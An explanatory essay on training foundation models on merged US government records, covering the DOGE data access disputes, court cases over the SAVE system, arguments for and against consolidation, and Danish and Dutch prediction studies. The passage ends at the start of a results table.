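# Training foundation models on consolidated government records

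## Government records, their merger, and what it means to train a model on them

Administrative records are the data a government collects in running its programmes, such as tax returns, personnel files and benefit claims. Agencies have mostly stored them in separate systems, one for each programme. Consolidation joins those systems so that an official can read one person's data together, and the US federal government has pushed hard for it since the start of 2025. Over the same period, foundation models have become ordinary tools. A developer trains a foundation model once on a very large dataset and then adapts it to many tasks. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, run on foundation models trained mainly on text. A developer could train one on a population's merged records in much the same way. Whether a government should do that, or let a company do it, is now a practical question. The United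 States is the main case because its merger is recent, large and still in the courts.

### What the records contain

Take an invented woman, Joan Pruitt, aged 52, who scheduled appointments at a veterans' hospital in Dayton, Ohio, until illness forced her to stop.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has her 2023 return. The return lists her address, her Social Security number and her son's, $58,200 in wages, $3,100 in casino winnings, a $9,000 early withdrawal from a retirement account, and the number of the bank account that received her refund.

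Joan's personnel file begins with her hiring in March 2011. It records every change in her grade and pay, her yearly ratings, her choice of health plan and eleven weeks of medical leave in 2023. If she had ever applied for a security clearance, the government would also have her Standard Form 86, on which applicants list past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts and debts.

Her benefits records start in January 2024, when she claimed disability insurance from the Social Security Administration (SSA). They include her doctors' reports, the date of the award and the monthly payment. Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people, later adds a line for each visit and prescription and a code for each diagnosis, including depression.

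Each office's files show little of Joan's life. Someone who reads all of them together learns that she gambles at casinos, withdrew money early from her pension, has a history of depression and used to have a log-in at a federal hospital.

These entries have properties that internet text lacks. In *DOGE threat*, the political scientist Allison Stanger pointed out in March 2025 that government databases follow whole populations over time, including people who never go online, and record what people did and what came of it. Social media posts mostly show what people chose to share. Stanger also called the records reliable because they follow standard formats and undergo audits. Some fields are reliable, but others are doubtful. In *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier recalled the claim that people over 150 years old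 were drawing Social Security, which came from the way an old programming language handled missing or odd dates. A model trained on the records is trained on such artefacts too.

### Why agencies kept them apart

In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a national databank. The proposal failed, and alarm over it eventually led to the Privacy Act of 1974, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. In 1988 Congress amended the Act to regulate computer matching, in which one agency compares its files with another's to find people in both. EPIC says Congress stressed then that it was not authorising central databases of personal data. EPIC has a stake in this reading of the history because it is suing the government over the present merger, though a federal judge came to a similar view in 2026.

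There were also practical reasons to keep the records separate. People file more honest tax returns when they trust that the tax agency won't share them, and Schneier gave this as the reason for restricting access to IRS data. He also described separation as a security measure. A thief who steals one employee's credentials can reach only part of the data in a divided system, but all of it after consolidation.

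The case for merging records starts with the problems caused by keeping them separate. Suppose Joan recovers and takes a job. Her new wages are reported to the IRS, but her disability payments continue until someone at SSA learns of the wages, and she may later have to repay thousands of dollars. President Donald Trump ordered agencies to share records in the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), with the stated purpose of removing duplication and helping the government "detect overpayments and fraud".

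### The merger since 2025

Two executive orders began the merger. On 20 January 2025, the day of his second inauguration, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with a small core in the president's office and teams inside the agencies. He also told agency heads to give that core full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems. Executive Order 14243, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", followed on 20 March. It extended such access to federal officials generally, for what Trump (2025), in *EO 14243*, called "pursuing Administration priorities" on waste, fraud and abuse. According to a summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), access includes consolidating records within and between agencies.

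The order also requires agency heads to obtain "unfettered access to comprehensive data from all State programs" that receive federal money, even where a contractor stores the data, according to the text in Akin Gump's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). These state-run programmes include food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The order limits this instruction to what is "consistent with law", and most of the litigation concerns that limit. When the Department of Agriculture demanded data on millions of food-assistance recipients, EPIC and others sued, and the department temporarily backed down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill Representative Houchin proposed that December, would write the order into statute so that a later president could not revoke it alone.

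DOGE had broad, poorly documented access to government data. According to Schneier, by mid-2025 its staff had got into data at places including the Treasury, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Medicare, Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. Treasury officials mistakenly gave one staffer, Marko Elez, the power to change data in a payment system. An audit of his email later showed that he had sent a spreadsheet of personal information to two officials at another agency, Michigan Public (2025) reported from court filings.

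The fullest official account so far is *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. It covers six agencies. Four of them reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal data, but did not give GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access. The other two, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, did not respond when GAO asked which systems the teams could use. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

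In an earlier audit, GAO found that the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments had given its DOGE team broad access to three payment systems before the necessary privacy controls were fully in place. By September 2026 the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

GAO auditors found no evidence that, between 16 April and 25 July 2025, DOGE staff entered the National Labor Relations Board systems they had asked to access. This finding favours DOGE, but it does not cover the log-in attempts that Schneier had described to Congress, which came from a Russian internet address and used DOGE staffers' correct passwords. His source was a press report of 15 April on a whistleblower's disclosure, so the reported attempts predate the period the auditors examined.

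DOGE's temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, the date Trump set when he created it. GAO noted that the wider office and the agency teams could continue, and Schneier had observed a year earlier that many DOGE people were already moving into ordinary agency jobs. The organisation's end is therefore weak evidence of who still has access.

The most concrete example of merging is at the Department of Homeland Security. Officials once used its Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) to check, one person at a time, whether someone born abroad qualified for a benefit. In 2025 the department, with DOGE's help, added bulk checks, linked SAVE to Social Security data for the first time and brought in the records of citizens born in the United States. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* that by April 2026 states had run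 more than 60 million voter records through SAVE, which had flagged 21,000 people as possible noncitizens, about one in 2,900. Some of them were citizens, including Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and naturalized as a teenager. He lost his Texas voter registration after he missed the deadline to prove his citizenship, and got it back with a renewed passport.

The courts have since moved in several directions:

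- On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan in Washington barred the use of the expanded system. She held that Congress had expressly prohibited this kind of centralising and that the agencies knew it, as Swenson and Hussein (2026), in *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, reported.
- Four states sued separately in Florida, and a judge there ordered the government to restore the same features for their use.
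- On 4 September the appeals court in Washington refused, by two votes to one, to revive the system. The majority thought the department had not properly made its argument, according to Martinez (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*.
- Later that month the Supreme Court let the government use SAVE for now. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) gives the vote as 6–3, and NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) appeared on 25 September.

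So the linked system is running, and the case over its legality is not finished.

Other transfers have gone ahead alongside it. *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (Hussein, 2026) reports that the IRS gave immigration enforcement the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. EPIC and Schneier, relying on press reports, both describe a plan for a single pool of records covering everyone, with the data-analysis company Palantir as a builder. Court rulings and audits document a more piecemeal arrangement, with links between particular systems, wide access for particular people, and some copies whose location nobody can confirm.

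### How a developer trains a model on records

Developers already know how to turn files like Joan's into training material, and researchers have done it with Danish, Dutch and English records. The first step is to put all of one person's entries in order of date, whichever agency they came from. The second is to translate each entry into a few symbols from a fixed list, which engineers call tokens. One token might mean "left job", another "disability claim", and another "income between $55,000 and $60,000", since exact sums would make the list endless. Joan's last few years might then read:

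*2023, age 49: medical leave, 11 weeks. 2023: early pension withdrawal. 2024, age 50: left job. 2024: disability claim.*

The sequence has no name in it. It hardly needs one, because few people in Ohio share that exact history.

The third step is the training itself. A model is in essence a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are the model weights. They start out random. The training software feeds in the first part of Joan's sequence, and the formula produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software then compares the result with what did come next. If the model gave "disability claim" a probability of 0.02, the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that number, about 3.9. The software works out which way to shift each weight to make the true token slightly more probable, and it shifts them all by a tiny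 amount. If the probability rises to 0.05, the loss falls to 3.0. Over a sequence of *T* tokens, the quantity to reduce is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token *t* | all the tokens before it).

The software repeats this for every position in every person's sequence, often several times. In a common variant, it hides tokens in the middle of a sequence and trains the model to predict them.

The model learns, without being explicitly taught, that illness often comes before job loss and that job loss often comes before a claim, because these patterns reduce its prediction error. Sometimes it also stores particular training examples, which can include rare details. Researchers call this memorization, and how often it happens with records is one of the main points in dispute.

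The result is a general model of how lives in the data tend to unfold. A developer can feed in the history of someone who was not in the training data and read off the likely next events, or adapt the model to a single question, such as who will need hospital care within a year. The weights contain no table of people, and they fit in a file, so anyone who copies that file has the model.

### Four things people call "using AI on government data"

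Much of the public argument runs together practices that treat records very differently. Suppose that SSA wants to know whether it is overpaying Joan.

The oldest method is an ordinary statistical model, which tax and benefits agencies were using to score cases long before foundation models. An analyst picks perhaps thirty facts about each past case, such as age, benefit type and months since the last review, then fits an equation that uses them to estimate the probability of an overpayment. A simple version of this equation has thirty-one numbers. An auditor can read them all, and they are too few to record anyone's history. More complex statistical models can hold more information, and a few types store actual training cases.

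With retrieval, when a caseworker asks a chatbot about Joan, the software looks up her rows in a database and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer, and its weights do not change. If SSA corrects or deletes a row, the next answer reflects the change, although a log of the old conversation may survive. The agency can also check, for each query, whether the caseworker may see the file. These are large practical advantages when data changes. *SSA 'corrects' millions of Social Security Number database files* (Robles, 2026) reported a mass revision of that kind in October 2026. A retrieval system would have picked up the changes at once, while a model trained on the old files would keep reflecting the old data until someone retrained it.

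Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model, usually one trained on text, by training it further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as 200,000 decided overpayment cases. The model learns how past examiners reasoned, along with their mistakes, and can memorize parts of the case files. Deleting Joan's file from the database afterwards does not change the weights.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which starts from random weights and uses the largest dataset the developer can get. When that dataset is a population's records, everything the model learns comes from them. Pretraining gains more from consolidation than any other use of the records, because a sequence that joins tax, work and health data shows links that no single agency's file contains. It is also the hardest use to undo, because the developer may have to retrain the whole model to be certain of removing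 one person's data.

A fifth situation, between retrieval and training, occurs when an employee pastes records into a chatbot that an outside company runs. This doesn't train a model at the time, but the company may keep the text and train a later model on it, depending on the contract and settings, which outsiders usually cannot see. Nover, in *Elon Musk's government takeover is powered by AI*, described reports that DOGE staff at the Department of Education had fed student-loan data with personal details into AI software. If the reports are true, the staff disclosed the data to a software provider, which may be unlawful in itself but is not evidence that a model was trained on it.

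A count of "AI uses" at an agency is uninformative for the same reason. The IRS has hundreds, some without a risk assessment, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general for tax administration also found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data-quality checks for its high-impact models. Both criticisms are fair, but neither bears on whether anyone has trained a foundation model on tax returns.

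### Has anyone trained a model on US federal records?

Schneier made the most direct claim that someone has trained a model on consolidated government records, or meant to. He told the House committee in 2025 that DOGE employees had taken data from a range of agencies "in order to, in part, train AI systems". He knows the field well and gave eight references in that testimony, but none for this clause. Later, under the label "AI training and processing", he described only processing data with AI tools outside monitored systems, which is closer to pasting records into an AI tool than to training a model on them. He may have known more than he could cite, or he may have used "train" loosely, so the sentence alone is little more than a lead.

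The White House denial is also narrow. Elon Musk led DOGE and also owns xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, and Stanger reported that the press secretary had denied that DOGE's data was being used to train Musk's AI models. The denial covers only Musk's models, and only up to early March 2025. It would still be true if an agency or another contractor had trained a model on the same data, so Schneier and the White House could both be right.

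Stanger had two reasons for doubt. SpaceX employees held government email addresses at the Federal Aviation Administration, which gave the data a possible route out, and Grok did not clearly deny having been trained on it. The email addresses are weak evidence, and Grok's answer is almost none, since a chatbot has no list of its training data to check.

Reuters reported that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok on federal data, but could not determine which data went in or how staff had set the system up. Specialists it consulted thought the arrangement could help train Grok, but this does not show that it did. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Beyer, mentions "reports of intentions" to train private models on sensitive data. It also describes an assistant for DOGE staff that ran on Grok-2 and was hosted on a staffer's own website. If that is accurate,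 federal material passed through a private server that no agency controlled. The lawmakers were repeating press accounts, though, and reported intentions do not establish that any training took place.

Court filings and audits since then have made the gaps in the record clearer but have not filled them. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected earlier testimony by SSA officials, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). A report on Rep. Larson's office website said the department admitted, among other corrections, that DOGE staff could still access personal data while a court order barred them from it. Staff had also shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for that purpose. MarketWatch quoted the filing's statement that SSA could not determine what they had shared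 there or whether it still existed. SSA therefore can neither rule out nor show that someone trained a model on the data.

GAO's September 2026 audit set out to describe which systems DOGE teams could enter and to test whether they followed security rules. It did not set out to examine AI training. SSA's inspector general began reviewing a complaint about a former DOGE employee in March 2026, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). In November the watchdog group American Oversight sued for emails and texts that might show who had the agency's data, including a copied Social Security database, and what they did with it. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) mentions an allegation that a former DOGE engineer wanted to use such data at a private employer, but does not allege that he wanted it for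 training.

None of these filings and audits establishes that anyone has trained a foundation model on US federal records. The January filing does show that DOGE staff moved some data outside approved systems and that SSA cannot say exactly what it was. The claim that DOGE staff ran federal data through AI tools rests on press reports and Schneier's testimony. Evidence of a training run would include a list of the datasets used, bills for computing time, and saved copies of the weights. Whoever ran the training would have these, but auditors and plaintiffs have so far mostly sought information from the agencies.

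## Three positions: train, keep apart, or use under limits

The debate over merging government records has three main positions. Some people want governments to combine the records and use an AI model on all of them. Others want agencies to keep the records in separate systems, and a third group would allow particular uses under strict conditions. Few people hold any of these positions without qualification. The most prominent advocate of merging may not want to train a model at all, and the writer who gave the fullest account of what training could achieve was warning against it.

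### Train on the merged records

On 12 February 2025, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, interviewed Larry Ellison, co-founder and chairman of the database company Oracle, by video link at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Ellison complained that a country keeps its data in about 3,000 databases, which makes it hard to give to an AI model. He said governments should "unify all of the national data" in one database that a model can read, and then "ask whatever question you like" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*).

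Ellison's main example was health. In remarks quoted in The Sociable's *Oracle’s Larry Ellison calls for a ‘single, unified data platform’* (2025), he pointed out that developers train today's models mostly on text from the public internet, which doesn't include people's medical records. He expected earlier diagnoses, better treatments and lower costs if models had a country's diagnostic data, health records and genomes. He also said AI would remove almost all the fraud from social programmes, and cited the misspending that Musk said DOGE had found. To protect privacy, he argued in the World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), every country should keep its data in its own secure data centres, just as it has its own ports and airports. Oracle sells databases and data centres, so Ellison would profit if governments took his advice.

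Ellison clearly supports consolidation, but it is less clear that he was asking anyone to train a model on the records. Unbreaking's *Data Security*, a timeline of the US merger, describes his speech as a call for a "massive AI-training effort". His words fit retrieval at least as well, since he wanted the model to have all the information it needed when someone asked a question. According to Computer Weekly, he distinguished the two at Oracle's conference that October, saying that companies train models on public data but that the greater value will come from models that reason over private data. TechFinitive's *Oracle’s Larry Ellison outlines AI future* explains that the product he was promoting works by retrieval.

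The best argument for going further and training on the records comes from Stanger, whose article was a warning about Musk's companies. She observed that a chatbot trained on the internet can repeat what people say about a policy but has no record of what the policy did. Medicare's files show which treatment each patient received and what happened afterwards. A model trained on millions of these histories could identify treatments that succeed where others fail, and the patients they work for. If tax and benefit records were added, the model could trace a policy's side effects through different groups over decades, then predict what a proposed change would do. Stanger extended the idea to public works, where a model might connect housing policy with ambulance response times.

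Joan's case shows why the merged sequence matters to this argument. If SSA paid for a retraining course for people who stopped work through illness, and a third of them left the disability rolls within two years, SSA's own files would make the course look like a success. IRS records show whether those people are now earning, and Medicare records show whether they are back in hospital. Together, the records distinguish people who left the rolls for a job from people who left because they missed a form. An analyst could check this by hand, but only after suspecting a problem. A model trained to predict every next event in every sequence might find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It would also learn from the records of people who never go online, whom internet text leaves out.

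In Britain the same ideas centred on a proposed national data library, which the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto with little detail. The fullest case for it is *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), by the Tony Blair Institute and The Entrepreneurs Network. The institute argued that "AI is only as powerful as the data it learns from" and that British departments hold much of their best data in forms unsuited to training. It proposed that developers train AI tutors on anonymised assessments and linked records of pupils' progress and later earnings. Linked health and benefit records could help design return-to-work programmes, and linked household records could identify families at risk of homelessness.

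The institute estimated that ten well-chosen projects might cost up to £200 million and return £1 billion, and that a mature library might be worth up to £13 billion a year. The £1 billion figure assumes that the new projects would match the return of an existing research programme, which was £5 for each £1 spent. That programme links records for researchers, so its results are better evidence for joining data than for training a foundation model on it.

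Ellison wanted one central store, but the institute wanted departments to keep their own records and the library to link them when an approved user needed them. Identifiable data would come in only after three to five years and under strict safeguards. Computer scientists at King's College London had a more direct plan for training. Their design was meant to yield large datasets for training AI models, according to the college's *King's scientists' plans for AI-ready National Data Library could turbocharge economy* (2025).

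However, Ellison and the institute are not independent of each other. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) found from the institute's accounts and US non-profit filings that Ellison gave the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged $218 million more. The institute published its library plan 13 days after the conversation in Dubai and used Ellison's word, "fragmented", to describe British data infrastructure. Former staff told the reporters that some of the institute's work abroad amounted to selling Oracle's products. The arguments may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for support from people without a stake in Oracle's sales.

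The library that the government built is much smaller. It is data.gov.uk, an open data portal from 2010, which the government renamed in June 2026. Ian Murray, then the digital minister, called it "the top skin for what we've already got" in an interview for O'Malley's *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*. On 19 October another minister, Stephanie Peacock, told the House of Commons that the team had added over 80 collection pages and that the portal listed more than 46,000 other datasets, according to UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). Lanman and Panayotova (2026) explained in *The National Data Library* in November that the portal links to files that public bodies have already published and does not store them. A model trained on those files would learn about coastal erosion and immigration totals, but nothing about any one person.

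The larger ambition remains. Murray told O'Malley that "in a utopian world" the library would also bring together the personal data that public bodies hold, for the benefit of the individual. The National Data Library (2026) team's October roadmap is more cautious. It includes data beyond open data only among its long-term aims, and it excludes hosting data and providing exchange tools. Meanwhile, the government is testing links between personal records in pilots outside the portal. One would explore joining data on earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills, according to *National Data Library* (2026), a government progress update. Another connects health, education and childcare data on young children in three local authorities. Neither pilot involves training a foundation model.

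### Keep the records apart

Schneier observes that the power of data depends on how people organise it as well as on how much they hold. Only someone who holds both Joan's tax return and her personnel file knows that a person with a federal hospital log-in gambles, which is the kind of fact a blackmailer looks for. The offices protect Joan from this just by staying separate, which is why Schneier told Congress that "significant security, privacy, and liberty interests are built into that separation".

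This is a strong argument because the protection doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. A rule against combining two files works only while officials obey it and their superiors enforce it. Keeping the files in separate systems with separate credentials still hinders a corrupt official or a future government that repeals the rule. Schneier told members of a bipartisan committee that consolidation should increase their fears, whether of tyranny at home, foreign spies or ordinary criminals.

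He thinks AI strengthens the argument because misuse used to be limited partly by the labour of searching. Software can read a hundred million files, which an official with a grudge could not. He had two further objections to training. The first is that it leaves "a permanent, untraceable record of the data" in a model that may return some of that data to its users. The second is that errors could do more harm. While the systems are separate, a wrong date in Joan's disability file can disrupt her disability payment. If several agencies rely on one model or one merged file, the same wrong date could mark her as a fraud suspect in all of them. A hostile government could also plant false records for a model to learn from.

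Stanger worries about concentrated power, which would be a risk even if the data never leaked. She imagined one company, and named xAI, with exclusive use of the government's records. Its advantage over other AI developers would be "almost insurmountable". The company could come to dominate health care because it alone knew which treatments worked. It could forecast markets with information that no rival had, and sell city governments planning systems that they could not then do without. Deleting names from the records would not help, since the power would come from patterns across the population. She thought a company could also use those patterns to influence elections.

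She did not object to the capabilities themselves, and wrote that some of them "could be beneficial under the control of accountable public agencies". In this she differs from Schneier, who counts the government among the possible abusers.

EPIC made the legal and civic case in comments to Representative Lori Trahan, who had asked in March 2025 for ideas on updating the Privacy Act. It gave the example of an agency that uses an AI system to set food assistance. A family whose payment falls may be unable to learn what data the developers trained the system on, whether that data was accurate, or how the system weighed it. Without that knowledge the family can't argue its case at a hearing, which EPIC regards as a denial of due process. EPIC also warned that users of a trained system can often extract training data and identify the people it describes. It answered the complaint that the Privacy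 Act slows agencies down by saying that "this friction is necessary".

EPIC wants Congress to require agencies to get people's written consent, usually when collecting their information, before training an AI system on it. The requirement would not ban training, but its effect might be close to a ban, at least for the purpose that interests Ellison and Stanger, because agencies hold decades of records from people whom nobody asked. If agencies started asking, the people who refused would probably differ from those who agreed, perhaps because they had more to hide or less trust in officials. A model trained only on the consenting group would no longer describe the whole population, and covering everyone is a large part of the case for using these records.

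The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has sued over DOGE's access, also objects to the retrieval version. Guariglia and Trujillo (2025), in *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information*, attacked the idea of a single "AI-queryable" database and called the efficiency argument for it dubious. Schwartz and Trujillo (October 2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, described two years of unlawful data merging that began with DOGE and moved on to transfers between other agencies and immigration enforcement. Thirteen former Palantir employees also protested in 2025 that combining data, "even with the noblest of intentions, significantly increases the risk of misuse", according to Unbreaking.

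### Use the records under limits

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, shared DOGE's goal. "AI can and should transform the federal government", he wrote in February 2025, just after the first reports that DOGE staff had put student-loan data into AI software. In *Using AI to Improve the Government* (Frazier, 2025) he noted that 37 federal agencies had already listed 1,757 uses of AI by late 2024. The Army Corps of Engineers used it to predict floods, and SSA used it to find people who qualified for benefits but were not receiving them. SSA's use shows that agencies can also use personal records to help people, in this case by giving them money they were owed.

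Frazier's limits were partly legal, since he thought DOGE was probably breaking the Privacy Act, and partly procedural. Guidance from the Biden administration required agencies to assess the impact of any use of AI that might affect people's rights or safety, test it, and wait for an independent evaluation before going ahead. They then had to keep monitoring the system. Frazier acknowledged that these requirements might be onerous and suggested a lighter alternative, a federal testing facility where specialists would quickly examine each application. Surveys show that most Americans are wary of AI, and he thought agencies that skipped such steps would delay the benefits they wanted.

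He did not discuss training a model on a whole population's records. A closer precedent is register research, in which scholars study entire populations through administrative records, which the Nordic countries call registers. Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands all have versions of it that work in roughly the same way. A researcher writes a question and lists the records needed to answer it. A panel decides whether the question justifies access. Staff at the statistics office join the records and replace names and identity numbers with codes. The researcher then works on them in a secure data environment, and staff check the results before anything leaves.

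In Britain, the Office for National Statistics runs such an environment for approved researchers. Its newer Integrated Data Service held more than 100 datasets in early 2025, including linked census, tax and health records. According to the UK Data Service's *Beyond 10,000*, Britain's social-science funder has invested in shared research data, with managed access, for nearly 60 years. Supporters of limits can point to a working arrangement that lets researchers learn from merged records without giving any official a general power to look people up.

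Ellison wanted a database that would let a government ask any question, whereas researchers using registers answer one approved question at a time. A foundation model fits this tradition badly because its developer trains it before anyone knows all the tasks it will serve, so a panel would have to approve a purpose nobody can state in full. The final check is also a problem because staff can see that a table of average earnings identifies no one, but nobody can read millions of weights that way. If the weights contain memorized records, releasing them would release the records too.

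One option is to train the model inside the secure data environment and keep the weights there. Researchers would bring their questions to the model, and a panel would approve each one. The components for this exist. Britain already gives researchers at Genomics England, a state-owned genetics company, a secure environment with enough computing power for demanding AI work. The drawback is delay. The Tony Blair Institute's main complaint about the present system is that approvals are slow, inconsistent and made one project at a time. It proposed a reader's pass for trusted users, a public list of approved projects, and a register of people who had abused their access.

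That remedy fits the third position as well as the first, and the second and third positions also overlap. EPIC, which opposes consolidation, wants Congress to fund wider use of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a result. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026, September) called for the Privacy Act to cover more and for independent oversight of how agencies comply with it. These proposals all rest on the belief that rules can be enforced. People who hold the second position doubt this because of evidence such as the GAO's finding that a Treasury bureau gave its DOGE team access to payment systems before the required controls were in place.

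### Who controls the model

Many of the loudest objections since 2025 have been to Musk, Palantir or Oracle, and would lose much of their force if a public agency trained the model on its own computers. Stanger's is the clearest example. Ellison's insistence on domestic data centres addresses foreign control but not her objection, because an American company could own the data centre. In Britain, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the government for depending on a few suppliers, including Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and warned that adversaries could exploit dependence on foreign ones. That criticism isn't specific to training and applies just as well to an ordinary payroll system.

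Public control would leave other objections unresolved. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* points out that whether a government builds or buys a model, outsiders can't see how it stores and processes data. Schneier's fear of a surveillance system applies, if anything, more strongly when the government holds the model.

The two disputes therefore call for different evidence. Contracts and audits could settle the dispute about control. They would show whether the supplier keeps a copy of the weights and may use them for other customers, whether the agency could move to another supplier within a year, and whether an independent auditor can test the model. Good answers would reassure Stanger, but they would not show that training was worth doing, because a model that reveals Joan's diagnosis does so whoever owns it.

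### Questions that evidence could settle

The remaining disagreements are about merging and training themselves. Most are questions of fact:

- Does a model trained on merged records predict what happens to people much better than an ordinary statistical model that uses a few facts from one agency? Researchers can test both on people whose records they held back. If the gain is small, the case for training shrinks to a case for joining a few files.
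- Can the model tell what a policy would cause, or only what usually comes next? People who sign up for a retraining course may have been likelier to find work anyway. Comparing the model's forecasts with the results of randomised trials would show whether Stanger's hopes for policy are realistic.
- Can someone who uses the model, or steals its weights, recover a person's record or work out a private fact? Testers can attack it and count their successes. If they did no better against people in the training data than against people left out of it, the charge that training makes a permanent record would lose most of its weight.
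- Does separation reduce the harm from theft? Schneier's reasoning suggests that it does. The Commons committee, on the other hand, blamed old, insecure and disconnected systems for putting citizens' data at growing risk. The numbers of people exposed in past breaches of divided and merged systems would help to decide between them.
- How much fraud or error would such a model find that existing checks miss, and how many innocent people would it flag for each real case? Ellison's claim about fraud depends on the first number, and EPIC's worry about due process on the second.
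- Do people withdraw when agencies share their records? The IRS has given immigration enforcement tens of thousands of addresses, so a fall in tax filing among immigrants would be a measurable cost. It would also make the records less complete for training.
- Do limits survive political pressure? An auditor could compare the uses that a panel approved with the uses that the system's logs show, before and after a change of government.

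Two disagreements are about values, though facts bear on both. One is whether a government may take information that people had to provide for a tax return or disability claim and use it for a purpose they never considered. EPIC says the government needs their consent. Advocates of the library tend to answer that everyone benefits. Agencies could explain to a random sample of people what training involves and ask whether they would refuse. If hardly anyone would, a consent rule would have little effect on the model, and there would be little reason to oppose it. Many refusals would make it hard to defend the claim that the public would approve.

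The other is how much risk to some people is acceptable in exchange for a benefit to others. Opinions on that depend partly on the size of the risk and the benefit, and partly on who bears the risk and who benefits. Suppose a model mainly endangered people with long medical files, such as Joan, while the savings went to taxpayers in general. Many people who would object to that might accept the same model if SSA used it to find disabled people who were missing out on payments.

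## What models trained on population records can predict

Supporters of training on merged records expect a model trained on millions of people's records to find patterns that analysts miss. Researchers can test part of this by comparing a foundation model with a simpler one on people whose outcomes were not in either model's training data. In 2023 a Danish team reported that a foundation model predicted clearly better. In 2026 the organisers of a stricter contest in the Netherlands reported that the two kinds of model performed almost equally, with the simpler one slightly ahead.

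### The Danish result

The Danish model life2vec did the most to popularise treating a life as text. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained it on national registers of work, pay, health, education and addresses for about six million people, covering 2008 to 2015. Each register entry became a short sentence of tokens. A wage payment, for example, might have one token each for the job, industry, town and income, with income sorted into 100 levels. A hospital visit had a token for the diagnosis. Every event also included the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008, so the model could distinguish a redundancy at 30 from one at 50, and a gap of a week from a gap of five years.

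The team first trained the model to fill in hidden tokens and to judge whether events were in a sensible order. They did not label the income tokens as amounts of money, but the model arranged all 100 in the right sequence, and it did the same with years of birth.

Savcisens and colleagues then trained it further to predict whether a person aged 30 to 55 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. Deaths at those ages are rare and hard to predict. They scored the predictions with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient corrected for people who had emigrated or gone missing. The coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The model scored 0.41, which the team reported as 11% better than competing methods. If the 11% is a relative improvement, the best competing method scored about 0.37.

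The gain was real but modest, and it was measured only against actuarial life tables, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. The team did not include gradient-boosted trees, the method later used to win the Dutch contest.

The team also used the model to predict people's answers to four questionnaire items about extraversion. It predicted all four more accurately than a recurrent neural network, an older design for processing sequences, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Savcisens and colleagues attributed much of the model's performance to the data, since the older design had also found a signal in it.

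### A contest against simpler methods

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dutch contest, in which many teams tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have a child in the next three years. The registers covered 5.9 million such people and held their incomes, jobs, benefits, education, housing and household histories, along with links to relatives, neighbours and colleagues. Apart from the absence of medical records, this is close to what a government would have after consolidating its tax and benefits files.

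Teams trained their models on 70% of the people. The organisers withheld the outcomes for the rest and scored the final predictions on about a million of those people. Twelve teams took part and submitted eleven working models. Each method had a team that wanted it to win, whereas a researcher who has built a new model usually sets up the older methods for comparison and may not put much effort into them.

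About 15% of the people had a child. A rule that predicted "no child" for everyone would therefore be right 85% of the time and useless, so the organisers used a score called F1, which ignores the easy correct answers. Take 1,000 people, of whom 150 go on to have a child. The winning model would flag about 175 of them, and 96 of those would turn out to be correct. Its precision, the share of flagged people who had a child, is 96 out of 175, or 0.55. Its recall, the share of the new parents it found, is 96 out of 150, or 0.64. F1 combines the two:

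F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / (0.55 + 0.64) ≈ 0.59.

A model scores 1 only if it flags every new parent and nobody else.

| Model | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
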